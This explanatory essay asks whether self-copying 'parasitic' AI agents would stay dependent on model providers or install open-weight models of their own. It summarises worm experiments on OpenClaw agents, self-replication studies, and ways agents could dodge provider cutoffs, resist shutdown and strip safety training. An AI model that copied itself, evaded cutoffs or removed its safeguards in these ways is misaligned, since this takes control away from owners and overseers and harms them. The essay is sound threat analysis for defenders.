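# Whether a parasitic AI would stay dependent on its hosts or acquire a model of its own

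## What a parasitic AI is and what independence would require

A parasitic AI is a set of instructions that spreads by copying itself and has no AI model of its own. It relies on models that other people own and run, which it reaches through hijacked AI agents, stolen computing power or stolen credentials. A more literal name is "host-dependent replicator", where the host is whichever legitimate agent, account or machine the instructions use.

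People who have thought about such programs disagree about how they would develop. Some think a parasitic AI would eventually download a freely available model, run it on a machine it controls and become an ordinary rogue agent that no AI company can switch off. Others think it would keep borrowing models, since the borrowed ones are better and somebody else pays for them. A population of copies might also contain both forms. The difference matters to defenders because an AI company can disable many borrowing copies at once by refusing them service, but has no comparable control over an agent that runs its own model.

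### Models, weights, harnesses and providers

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It is stored as a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model without its maker. Running a model, which engineers call inference, requires expensive graphics processors (GPUs) for capable models.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They send text over the internet to a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. A customer's software reaches the provider through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls on another) and identifies itself with a secret key, which the provider can cancel. The flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning that customers can use them but cannot obtain the weights. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight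 model, and no one can recall a copy once it has been downloaded. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, notes that misuse of open-weight models in particular is harder to prevent and trace.

A model by itself is not an agent. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it needs at least memory, which carries information from one call to the next, and tools, which let it act on its surroundings. The software that supplies both is called the harness. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), makes the distinction this way: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it." The harness sends the model the current state of the task, checks the reply for any request to use a tool, runs the tool and returns the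 result, repeating these steps until the task is done. It also selects what goes into the model's limited context window and saves notes between sessions, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes.

### Why an agent can copy itself without copying a model

OpenClaw, which became popular in late January 2026, made this division of labour widely visible. It is an open-source harness that people install on their own computers or rented servers and connect to a model of their choice. A handful of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values and style of communication, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. AGENTS.md holds the agent's working rules. Other files record what it has learned and what it still has to do.

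In *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong essay of 5 March 2026, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax put the size of these identity files at about 50 KB, or some eight thousand words of plain English. The weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte. Only the identity files have to be copied to a new machine, which can download the public harness from the OpenClaw repository or from any of the tens of thousands of copies other users have made. The model stays on the provider's servers and answers the new machine's calls as it does any other customer's.

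The essay illustrates this with a harmless case. Alice has an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and asks it to make a copy of itself on a hosting service where she has an account. Overnight the agent rents a server in her name, installs the harness, copies over its identity files and starts the new instance. The two agents have the same personality and aims, and no weights have moved. In the worrying cases, no human is in control any longer, or the agent is doing harm, for instance by running scams. In the discussion below the essay, eggsyntax remarked that people new to the idea often assumed that a self-copying AI must copy its model.

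The identity files are not tied to a particular model, so an owner can easily change the model an agent runs on, though the agent may then behave somewhat differently. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, so an agent's behavior depends partly on its harness. A copy that changes its model keeps its instructions but loses some of the fit between model and harness.

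### Degrees of dependence

Parasitic AIs can depend on others to very different degrees, and the useful way to classify them is by who can still turn them off.

The most dependent form of parasitic AI is text inside a hijacked agent. The instructions sit among the files of someone else's agent and run on that agent's harness, model and server, while its owner pays the bills. Nearly everyone involved can stop it. The owner can delete the text or shut the agent down, the hosting company can stop the server, the harness developers can close the gap that let the text in, and the model provider can suspend the account or screen for the text. But someone has to notice the text first, and acting is harder for the provider because the account belongs to a paying customer who has done nothing wrong.

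A parasitic AI becomes somewhat freer when it runs its own harness on a server and calls a provider's model with stolen or bought access. BobClaw's copy would be an example if Alice lost control of it. Such an AI no longer depends on the owner of a hijacked agent, but it still depends on the hosting company, the model provider and whoever handles its money. If it uses a stolen key, the rightful holder can cancel it. *Personality Self-Replicators* examines each of these ways of stopping the agent. Hosting companies can deal with an agent that runs openly on an ordinary server, but they first have to notice it, and it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Card payments are easy to block. Cryptocurrency is probably harder to block, though eggsyntax admitted not knowing how hard.

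The provider has the strongest position because it may be serving thousands of copies. A provider cutoff, which withdraws access from all the copies together, is the only measure that could end an outbreak at once. eggsyntax judged that a cutoff would only partly work because an agent can move to another provider, but observed in March 2026 that only the most sophisticated models could then sustain a long-running agent, which left few places to move to. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* considers groups of agents that already run on several companies' models and dozens of cloud services at once, and concludes that they would be extremely difficult to dismantle. A cutoff by any one company would reach only part of such a group.

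The makers of closed models lose all control over a parasitic AI when its harness calls an open-weight model on somebody else's server. The server may belong to a company that sells inference on open-weight models, or to a laboratory or hobbyist who has left one accessible. The organisation that trained the model cannot intervene, because it is not running it. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Into the mist*, an issue of his newsletter *Import AI*, that once open-weight models are good enough to support OpenClaw-style agents, the ability to control those agents through proprietary platforms "drops to zero". That is right about proprietary platforms, but the server's operator can still block the caller or turn the machine off, and so can the company that hosts the harness. However, there are many such operators, and each sees only its own traffic.

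The least dependent form, a weight-bearing agent, runs its own copy of an open-weight model on machines it has captured or rented. No model provider can refuse it service, but others can still cut off its hardware, money or connections: the owner of a captured machine can disconnect it, a cloud company can end a lease, a payment service can freeze funds, and an internet provider can cut the line. Computing power would also remain a constraint, since Clark added that such agents would spread according to its availability. *Personality Self-Replicators* says shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, and it is hardest when an agent combines an open-weight model with hosting that no one company controls. The essay's example of such hosting is Moltbunker, a project advertised as a way for agents to run and copy themselves across a decentralised network. eggsyntax thought Moltbunker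 was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

In this dispute, the switch means moving from any of the other forms to the one in which the agent carries its own weights. Changing providers does not count. Neither does calling an open-weight model on a borrowed server, although that already puts the agent beyond the reach of the companies with the most to lose from it. A parasitic AI can download open weights, so it does not need to steal a closed model's. eggsyntax rated such theft a much more dangerous threat, because a model able to steal its own weights and run elsewhere would have to be very advanced, but also much harder to carry out, because the files are huge and some companies have begun to guard them.

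To switch successfully, the agent needs an open-weight model good enough to carry out its instructions over long tasks. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an interval known as the open-weight lag, and an agent could end up with a model too weak to follow its own instructions. The agent also needs to get and keep a machine with enough GPU capacity, and to have the skill to install the model, run it and connect its harness to it. Finally, the agent has to try to switch. This is a matter of propensity rather than ability, and an agent with all the means might never try.

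Independence here means independence from model providers. An agent that runs its own weights on a captured machine still uses someone else's electricity. Independence also doesn't always make an agent harder to catch. An agent without its own weights, running on an obscure host and making a modest number of calls to a provider, may be less conspicuous than one that occupies a rented GPU server and must pay for it every month.

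### Where the idea came from

Early work on self-copying AI was mostly about weights. In the standard picture, which researchers had worked out in some detail by 2023 and called "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model gets hold of its own weights, finds computers to run them on and earns the money to keep running.

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, mainly follows that picture. However, it measures the component skills separately, so obtaining computing power or money is tested apart from copying weights. It also includes an "API only" case, in which the agent copies itself and keeps calling a provider's model. The published discussion of that case seems to have been limited. A former member of the institute, commenting on *Personality Self-Replicators*, recalled failing to persuade colleagues to include much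 about copying the harness alone, although they had analysed it a good deal internally.

Steven McCulloch reached a similar idea through economics in *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, a 13 December 2025 essay. His threshold is the point where an agent earns more than it spends. The agent in his story takes freelance programming jobs, pays a provider for every word its model produces, and spends its surplus on copies of itself that inherit its notes on what has worked. McCulloch offered the story as an illustration and did not forecast dates. On the scale above, his agents have bought their access, and they multiply into the thousands without acquiring a model of their own.

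OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for such agents, then made the idea concrete. *Personality Self-Replicators* was the first essay to treat host-dependent copying as a separate threat with its own evaluations and countermeasures. eggsyntax acknowledged that others had conceived of it earlier, referring readers to McCulloch in a note of 18 March 2026 and, in another of 25 March, crediting the RepliBench team with unambiguously conceiving of the issue.

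The terminology is still unsettled. One reader of the essay objected that "personality" invites confusion with the characters that chatbots play, and another suggested "prompt viruses". "Parasitic AI" also has a competing use. An earlier essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, applies it to chatbot personas that spread by persuading their human users to pass them on. eggsyntax explicitly set that phenomenon aside because the copying at issue here needs no human help. In April 2026, *Persona self replication experiment* described a related case. It reported that a chatbot persona, with help from a stronger model and access to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), had directed its own transfer onto GPT-4o and, less faithfully, onto the open-weight Llama-70B. In that case the copy is stored in the model's weights rather than in a set of portable files.

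### A laboratory example: AgentWorm

The most dependent form already exists in the laboratory. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether text could spread by itself from one OpenClaw agent to the next. They first described the work in March 2026 under the title *ClawWorm*. In computer security, a worm is a program that spreads between machines without anyone's help. This one consists of ordinary language and needs no server access, API credentials or weights of its own, because each agent it reaches supplies the model.

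The researchers ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents with default settings on a single computer, inside an isolated network, and let them exchange messages through a simulated chat channel. They planted the text in one agent by hand and then measured only what the agents did by themselves. They tested every combination of three transmission routes, three kinds of harmful instruction and five models fifty times each, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent wrote the text into its own configuration file, acted on it after a restart, and then passed it on during a routine exchange.

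By that standard the worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The model made a large difference:

| Model inside the agent | Full success |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% |

The averages also varied by route, from 51% to 82%. In a separate test of chains up to five agents long, the text travelled 4.8 steps on average by the best route and 3.0 by the worst, where each model had to rewrite the text and the wording gradually became less effective. No infected agent ever removed the text itself, and the text survived in all 90 trials that followed an infection through five restarts. Some agents declined to carry out the harmful instruction but still passed the worm on. Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers.

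The paper also projects an epidemic. It assumes 40,000 identical agents, each in contact with k = 5 others per cycle of interaction, a success rate s for each contact, and a fraction γ of infected agents that their owners clean up in each cycle. The share of agents infected in the long run is then

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + k·s).

With the most resistant model (s = 0.40) and 5% of infections cleaned up per cycle, this comes to about 95%. With half cleaned up per cycle, it is still 37%, or 58% with the most compliant model. These figures depend more on the assumptions than on the experiment. Nobody measured the five contacts, and real agents differ in their models and settings. The projection also leaves out provider cutoffs, which are important to the question of dependence. Its clean-up term removes infections at a steady rate, whereas a cutoff would disable every copy that relies on that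 provider in the same hour.

OpenClaw's own sandbox, an optional setting that walls the agent off from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely. But Zhang and colleagues found that none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle. Adapted versions of the worm's text worked about as well against Hermes Agent, an independently written harness, which suggests that the weakness lies in the general design.

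Zha and Wang's *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) supports that reading. They tested three agent frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the developers prepare fixes, and their text spread from one framework to another across three steps without being adapted to the next. They withhold most of their measurements for the same reason and rate the agents' compliance only as "high" or "lower". The paper is therefore good evidence that such worms can cross between products, but it gives little indication of how often they would.

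In both experiments, people wrote the text and released it on purpose. AgentWorm did not have to earn money, find a server or decide where to go next, so its success rates are not evidence of whether an agent would begin to copy itself unprompted. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the agents shared one physical machine. The trials do show that copying without weights works on widely used software, where the copied text runs on the host's model and the host's owner pays for it.

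## The case that it would acquire its own model

The clearest statement of this view is eggsyntax's comment on *Personality Self-Replicators*, replying to a reader who thought the essay separated self-copying agents too sharply from rogue AI. eggsyntax argued that copying a personality and copying a model "will effectively merge into a single threat" once models can reliably steal their own weights and run them elsewhere, or once agents can run on open-weight models. Running its own model would then typically be the better strategy for a misaligned agent (one whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it), because an agent with its own model is much harder to shut down. eggsyntax expected some niches to remain for the lighter, dependent form, but thought the claim would mostly hold.

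Downloading a public file is far easier than stealing a closed model, so the open-weight condition would probably come first. The argument for that case has four steps:

1. While a replicator borrows its model, the model's provider and the owners of its hosts can end the whole lineage, meaning the original and every copy descended from it.
2. An agent with enough stolen computing power can remove its dependence on the provider by running an open-weight model there.
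3. Whoever holds a model's weights can train away its refusals, whereas a borrowed model may decline to go on with the work.
4. Replicators that are able to switch will therefore switch.

The first three steps are empirical claims, supported by evidence of uneven quality. The last is a prediction that does not follow from the others alone, because an agent might be better off with its own model and still never get one. For the prediction to hold, either some agent has to see the advantage and act on it, or copies that happen to switch have to outlast those that do not.

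### Who can end a dependent lineage

A provider can end a dependent lineage only if it can tell which customers to refuse, and it may not be able to. In the same discussion, eggsyntax pointed out that providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) every day, and that successful agents would try to blend into this traffic. If providers cannot find the copies, an agent gains little by escaping them. The case that a parasitic AI would acquire its own model is therefore strongest where providers are good at detection.

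Researchers who build self-spreading software already treat provider access as a weakness. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental worm that works out its own attacks as it moves through a closed test network. They ran it on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU so that it wouldn't depend on commercial access, which a company could monitor or revoke. When the worm captures a machine with a GPU, it installs a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model. Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation", and that refusals and rate limits on commercial platforms do not affect it.

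The worm's human designers gave it its own model from the start, so the experiment is not evidence that a dependent agent would decide to switch to one. It does show that the advantage of having its own model is large enough for engineers to accept a weaker one.

The switch removes only one of the two controls in the first step of the argument, because the owners of captured machines still have theirs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these owners could still stop this worm by isolating machines, fixing the flaws and cancelling stolen credentials.

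However, the control that remains is much slower to use, because owners have to find and clean their machines one at a time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, reports that each replication in its experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. It compares this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, according to the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report. The comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the agents in the study already knew where their next target was. But the difference would still be large if replication took many times longer outside the laboratory.

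*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if someone releases a dangerous model that can run on an unmonitored computer cluster, stopping people from running it may become effectively impossible. The paper focuses on models capable of catastrophe, but says that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. An early parasitic AI that switched to a small open-weight model would more likely be one of these. It would be hard to remove, but that alone would not make it very dangerous.

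### Whether an agent could remove the dependence

The experiments by Air and colleagues come closest to testing an AI's switch to a model of its own. They told agents to break into a prepared machine and leave a working model and harness there. Some of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, closed models whose weights they could not copy, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, the Opus 4.6 agents succeeded 81% of the time and the GPT-5.4 agents 33% of the time.

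An agent that relied on a provider set up a system that could work without one, which is mechanically the switch from depending on a host to having its own model. In a minority of successful runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models, instead of copying them from the starting machine. They did this without anyone suggesting it, and Air and colleagues saw it most often with Opus 4.6.

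However, the researchers had ordered the replication and had given each target a single, easy weakness and a suitable GPU. They think finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the lab. Their results support the claim that an agent can end its dependence once it has the right machine, but provide little evidence of how often it would get one.

The evidence on refusals is older and more plentiful. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews studies that found safety training to be shallow and cheap to reverse. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that further training weakened a model's safeguards even when the data was harmless. Many of these results concern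 models from 2023, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. It also lists reliable methods of making a model "unlearn" dangerous capabilities as research still to be done.

Zhan and colleagues, in the same review, also removed a closed model's protections, through its provider's fine-tuning service. A provider can withdraw an altered closed model from its servers, but nobody can recall an altered open-weight model.

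Switching models would not by itself free an agent from refusals, though. In the first stage of the Palisade experiments, the unmodified Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs (62%), while Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 (10%). The comparison is loose because the instructions varied between runs and the two models received different mixes of them. Still, an agent that replaced a closed model with an ordinary open-weight one could end up with a model that refuses more often. To get fewer refusals, the agent would have to retrain the new model or find a version that someone else had already altered.

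### An agent that plans to switch

The idea that an agent would choose independence goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. In one of his examples, a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist shutdown, break into other machines and copy itself, although no one had programmed it to do so. Omohundro (2016) explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot that wants to play good chess cannot play once it is turned off, so it should try to stay on. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps.

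A parasitic AI has some goal, such as earning money or spreading a message, and it cannot pursue that goal if a provider cuts it off. Having its own model would remove that risk, and the captured GPU would be useful for almost any goal, so the agent has a reason to acquire both. The argument does not require the agent to value survival for its own sake.

To switch to its own model, the agent must understand that it depends on a provider, expect the provider to act against it, and judge that the added safety is worth running on a model that is probably weaker. It must also see a copy running on a different model as continuing its own project. An agent that cared only about its instructions might be content to move them to a new model, but one that identified with its original model would have less reason to switch.

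Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification matters because AI companies train their models to accept correction and shutdown. He shows that a goal-directed agent would have a reason to seek independence, but not that any existing agent acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges the evidence insufficient to determine whether the capabilities and propensities of today's systems would lead to a loss of control.

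A criminal who writes a parasitic AI could also do the planning for it. The criminal can foresee a cutoff as easily as Guan and colleagues did, and can instruct the agent to install a model whenever it finds a suitable machine. The agent then only has to follow that instruction, and the Palisade experiments show that some agents will.

### Lineages that switch without a plan

The switch could also spread without any agent or author intending it. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes the general mechanism. Copies differ because an agent mutates whenever it adds a line to its own identity files. Some copies spread more than others, and their changes become more common. The essay defines the fittest agents as the ones that spread, whether through better planning, stronger motivation or easier access to resources. This process can produce agents that carry their own model weights only if three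 conditions hold.

A variant that switches to its own model must first arise, which could happen by accident. An agent might install a local model to save money, or because its provider was briefly unavailable, and then leave the setting in place. Agents that edit their own files deliberately would produce useful variants faster than random copying errors do. One reader of the essay expected many agents to look for ways to improve themselves and to launch copies with those improvements, in which case a single family of replicators could soon occupy every niche near the original one.

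An agent's copies must also inherit its switch to its own model. If the agent installs a model on one machine but its copies keep calling the old provider, they will still stop working when that provider cuts off access. The agent can pass on the weights, as in the Palisade experiments, where open-weight models copied their own weights to the next machine and the new copy sometimes repeated the process. Or it can pass on a few lines of text that tell each copy to download a model when it finds a GPU. The text is much easier to copy than the weights, but it doesn't help a copy that never reaches a suitable machine.

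Finally, the gain in survival must exceed the cost. A weight-bearing agent needs scarcer machines and probably has a weaker model, so it will usually reproduce more slowly. How much slower it can afford to be depends on the cutoffs. Suppose that dependent copies multiply by a factor R each month, and that each month there is a chance c of a cutoff that removes a fraction f of them. Their long-run monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, is

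ln R + c · ln(1 − f).

Copies that carry their own model weights multiply by a factor W, which already accounts for the extra resources they need and the machines that owners take back. These copies come to dominate if ln W is larger than the expression above.

Suppose dependent copies double every month and face a 20% monthly chance of a cutoff. If each cutoff removes 99% of them, they shrink in the long run by about 20% a month, and copies that carry their own model weights will replace them even if those grow by only 10% a month. If each cutoff removes only half, the dependent copies grow by about 74% a month and stay far ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that selection for the switch depends on how thorough cutoffs are as well as how often they happen. A lineage spread over several providers would lose fewer copies each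 time, and might never face enough pressure to make the switch worthwhile.

Timing matters more for selection than for planning. An agent that plans can switch to its own model because it expects a cutoff next month. Selection has no foresight, so a variant with its own weights must already exist when the cutoff comes, having survived a period in which it grew more slowly than its relatives. A provider that acts early may therefore end a lineage before any copy has switched, while one that acts late will leave behind the copies that no longer need it. Similarly, eggsyntax recommended that organisations prepare in advance, since they might be able to suppress such agents before they had spread far but perhaps not afterwards.

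### Clark's question and the Rogue Replication scenario

Clark made his remark about open-weight models ending companies' control over agents in February 2026, in a list of questions prompted by Moltbook. He did not say how the agents would come to run on those models, but this hardly mattered for his purpose, since their owners could choose one. One popular post he noticed was about how it feels to change identity when the underlying model changes from Claude 4.5 Opus, which is closed, to Kimi K2.5, which is open-weight. Humans wrote or prompted an unknown share of Moltbook's posts, so this one is weak evidence about agents, but moving an agent from a closed model to an open one was evidently a familiar idea by then.

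Clark also asked what would happen if agents had a currency to trade in, and if they began offering to pay humans for tasks. An agent that could pay people could get someone to rent a GPU server for it, so it would not have to capture one.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), Alvin Ånestrand's variant of the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gives a more detailed picture. In it, a model capable of replicating without human control exists by early 2026, but the first wave of rogue AIs begins about six months later, when someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others set it loose on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get started. The population reaches about 100,000 by November 2026. Roughly 70% of these agents concentrate on making money, and they spend most of it on more computing power.

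Early in 2027, the weights of Agent-2, a much stronger model, leak. Within a month of its first deployment for cyberwarfare, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and it soon replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. The number of rogue AIs rises to about a million. Governments respond mainly by monitoring computing power and making cloud companies check who their customers are, since no model provider can refuse service anymore.

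Ånestrand agrees with eggsyntax about what makes the difference, because his first wave depends on an open release rather than a more capable model. The replacement by Agent-2 also resembles selection, with agents on a better model displacing those on a worse one. But his rogue AIs run their own models from the beginning, so the scenario does not show that dependent agents would turn into independent ones. If people can launch the independent form directly, the parasitic form may not be a necessary stage. The dates are also doubtful, because in mid-2026, when the first wave was due, the replication that Guan and Air and their colleagues reported was still taking place on machines the researchers had set up.

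### Most lineages would die out

One objection to the evolutionary version of the argument is that most lineages would die out before they evolved anything. eggsyntax raised this objection, remarking that plenty of lineages go extinct and that the ability to mutate and spread does not guarantee success. A lineage's survival would depend largely on how well its agents hid from providers and how the average mutant compared with its parent. A careless edit to an identity file can easily leave an agent worse at its work or unable to start.

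Defenders of the switch can accept that nearly all lineages fail. They need only a few that switch and then survive. If each lineage has a chance p of doing so, and the lineages succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each lineage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring its own model, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with a hundred lineages and about 63% with a thousand. The more modest claim is then that most parasitic AIs would disappear without acquiring a model, but those that lasted for years would tend to have one.

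People can also start again after a parasitic AI dies out. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites Emotet, a family of malicious software that police from eight countries disrupted in 2021 through seizures and arrests. It was spreading again within a year. Someone who loses a parasitic AI to a cutoff can release another with instructions for installing a model, so a failed lineage may still improve the next attempt.

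The weak point of this reply is that it assumes lineages succeed or fail independently. Lineages that use the same harness, look for the same kinds of machine and download the same few open-weight models would often fail for the same reason. If the available models were too weak to keep an agent going, or hardly any GPU servers were within reach, a thousand lineages would have little more chance than one.

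## The case that it would go on using other people's models

The opposing view is that a parasitic AI would gain little from a model of its own, even once it could install one. The models it can borrow are better than the ones it could run, copies made only of text fit in more places, and an agent that might be cut off by one provider can hold accounts with several. No single writer seems to have set out this position in full. The support for it comes from a critic of rogue-AI forecasts, from economic accounts of agents that earn the money they run on, and from how criminals, spies and security researchers have used language models in malicious software.

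### Renting a better model

The strongest models are still closed. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, appeared in July 2026 with test results close to those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading closed models at the time. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that its makers had tuned it to the tests at some cost to its general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six.

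Even a penalty of a few months can matter, because agents work in long chains of steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that could finance themselves, describes this accumulation of error as a central technical obstacle. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Over 200 steps, a model that is right 99.5% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 13%. Real agents catch some of their errors, which would narrow the gap, but a small difference in reliability can still decide whether an agent can support itself.

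Renting also keeps the agent up to date. When a provider releases a better model, an agent that rents only has to change one setting, whereas an agent that runs its own model has to download another very large file and may need bigger machines. Progress in open-weight models helps the renting agent too, because many companies sell access to them. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, an agent therefore gives up less capability by switching to its own model, but it has no more to gain from the switch. The gain has to come from avoiding being cut off by a provider or from training away refusals.

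### Small copies in many places

An agent made only of text can move almost anywhere. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax estimated that an agent's files, including its history and to-do lists, would total about a megabyte and take about a second to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. A terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days on the same connection, or a little over two hours on a rented server with a gigabit connection. The difference in upload time is therefore greatest on the ordinary machines that a hijacked agent is likely to occupy.

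Ecologists call a species r-selected if it produces many offspring and puts few resources into each, and K-selected if it produces a few and puts more into each. One reader of the essay expected text-only replicators to be strongly r-selected. eggsyntax thought slower-reproducing forms could also exist, though they might come later.

Eggsyntax expected some niches to remain for the dependent form, and the essay mentions several places that could serve. Hugging Face, Oracle Cloud and a hosting company called Render all offer free hosting on modest machines, which can run a harness but not a capable model. An owner's laptop with an agent installed is another. The concession establishes only that dependent replicators could survive somewhere, and leaves open whether a lineage with a choice would stay there.

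A lineage can get some of the security of having its own weights by keeping accounts with several providers. Suppose each provider has a 20% chance of finding and blocking a lineage in a given month. If a lineage uses three providers that act independently, its chance of losing all access that month is 0.2³, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if it uses only one. If one provider blocks it, the lineage can replace that account while the other two keep it running.

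Providers may not act independently, though. If they share evidence or search for the same telltale text, they could block the lineage within days of each other. An agent may also reach its providers through a reseller such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. That makes it easy to change models but adds another company that can refuse service. Qu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That is a limited claim, because defenders would still achieve a good deal by keeping such agents rare.

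### Whether a self-run model could compete

In an online discussion in 2026, one participant predicted that AIs able to copy and maintain themselves across the internet would appear well before AIs able to improve themselves recursively. A critic doubted this on economic grounds. Running Kimi K3 on one's own hardware is so difficult that a person can become mildly famous for doing it. It is also expensive, especially for someone who cannot spread the cost over many customers, and the largest models keep growing. Ordinary users can settle for a smaller open-weight model that does most of what they want. A rogue AI can't, because it has to compete for computing power and hosting with legitimate and criminal rivals, many of which use frontier models.

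The critic argued that a model's value depends on which models other people have. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011, when the alternatives were crude statistical text generators, could probably have become a millionaire. A business that relied on GPT-3 today would lose to competitors with the same idea and a current model. The critic thought this also explained why so few people earn the passive income from AI that many articles promise, since better-resourced organisations have the same tools.

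Another participant understood the critic to mean that present models are too slow and expensive to run amok, and thought it unwise to rely on that. This participant argued that later models would do the same work far more cheaply, and that AIs could also write effective self-spreading malware to further their goals. The critic replied that the issue was competition rather than absolute cost. However capable small models become, they will compete for resources with very large ones funded by national governments.

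The two were partly talking about different kinds of task. In some, the outcome depends on relative ability. A freelancer loses the job to a better freelancer, and a fraudster has to get past filters that also improve. Other tasks have a fixed standard. A computer with an unrepaired flaw stays as easy to break into when better models appear, unless someone uses one to repair it. As costs fall, small models that a replicator runs itself will meet more of these fixed standards, and a replicator that only persists and copies itself may not need to do much else. The critic's argument is therefore stronger against replicators that have to earn what they need than against those that steal it.

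Even an agent that rents a frontier model has no advantage over its competitors, since they have the same tool, and the critic was sceptical of self-sustaining rogue AI in general. The argument therefore shows only that if any replicator can support itself in competition with well-funded rivals, one with a frontier model is more likely to do so than one with a small model of its own.

### Agents that pay for their own access

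In *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, McCulloch imagines an agent that supports itself by freelancing. A human gives it $50 and then leaves it alone. It earns $40 by building a web page, spends $30 of that on calls to its provider's model, and keeps $10. It is instructed to launch a copy, with $50 to start on, whenever its balance passes $150. McCulloch thought in December 2025 that no agent could yet do this unsupervised for long, because agents still got stuck and spent money repeating the same steps. Later in the essay he imagines a cloud company that prospers from customers who pay in cryptocurrency. The company's logs show millions of calls to model providers.

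Qu and colleagues treat the same idea more formally and divide the path to independence into four levels. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money. An agent reaches the next level when its expected revenue covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, and the costs include running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. An agent that meets this condition may still run on a single host, whose owner can switch it off however much money it has. At the third level, the agent launches copies elsewhere, and the lineage survives if new copies start faster than defenders remove old ones. At the fourth, it also revises its strategies and code as conditions change.

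None of the four levels requires the agent to hold a model's weights. The term C_inf covers payments to a provider as well as the cost of running GPUs. Qu and colleagues also describe services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold without the legal identity a bank would require. An agent could thus escape its host and reach the highest level while still paying a provider for all its use of a model.

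For such an agent, the choice between renting a model and running one is a make-or-buy decision of the kind that companies face. Renting is the better choice as long as

R_b − C_b − L > R_o − C_o

where R_b and C_b are revenue and costs with a borrowed model, R_o and C_o are the same quantities with the agent's own model, and L is the expected loss from provider cutoffs. A better model raises R_b. A provider that serves thousands of customers from the same GPUs can keep C_b low, while an agent's own GPU may sit idle between calls. Accounts with several providers reduce L. The case for switching depends mostly on L being large, and nobody has measured it.

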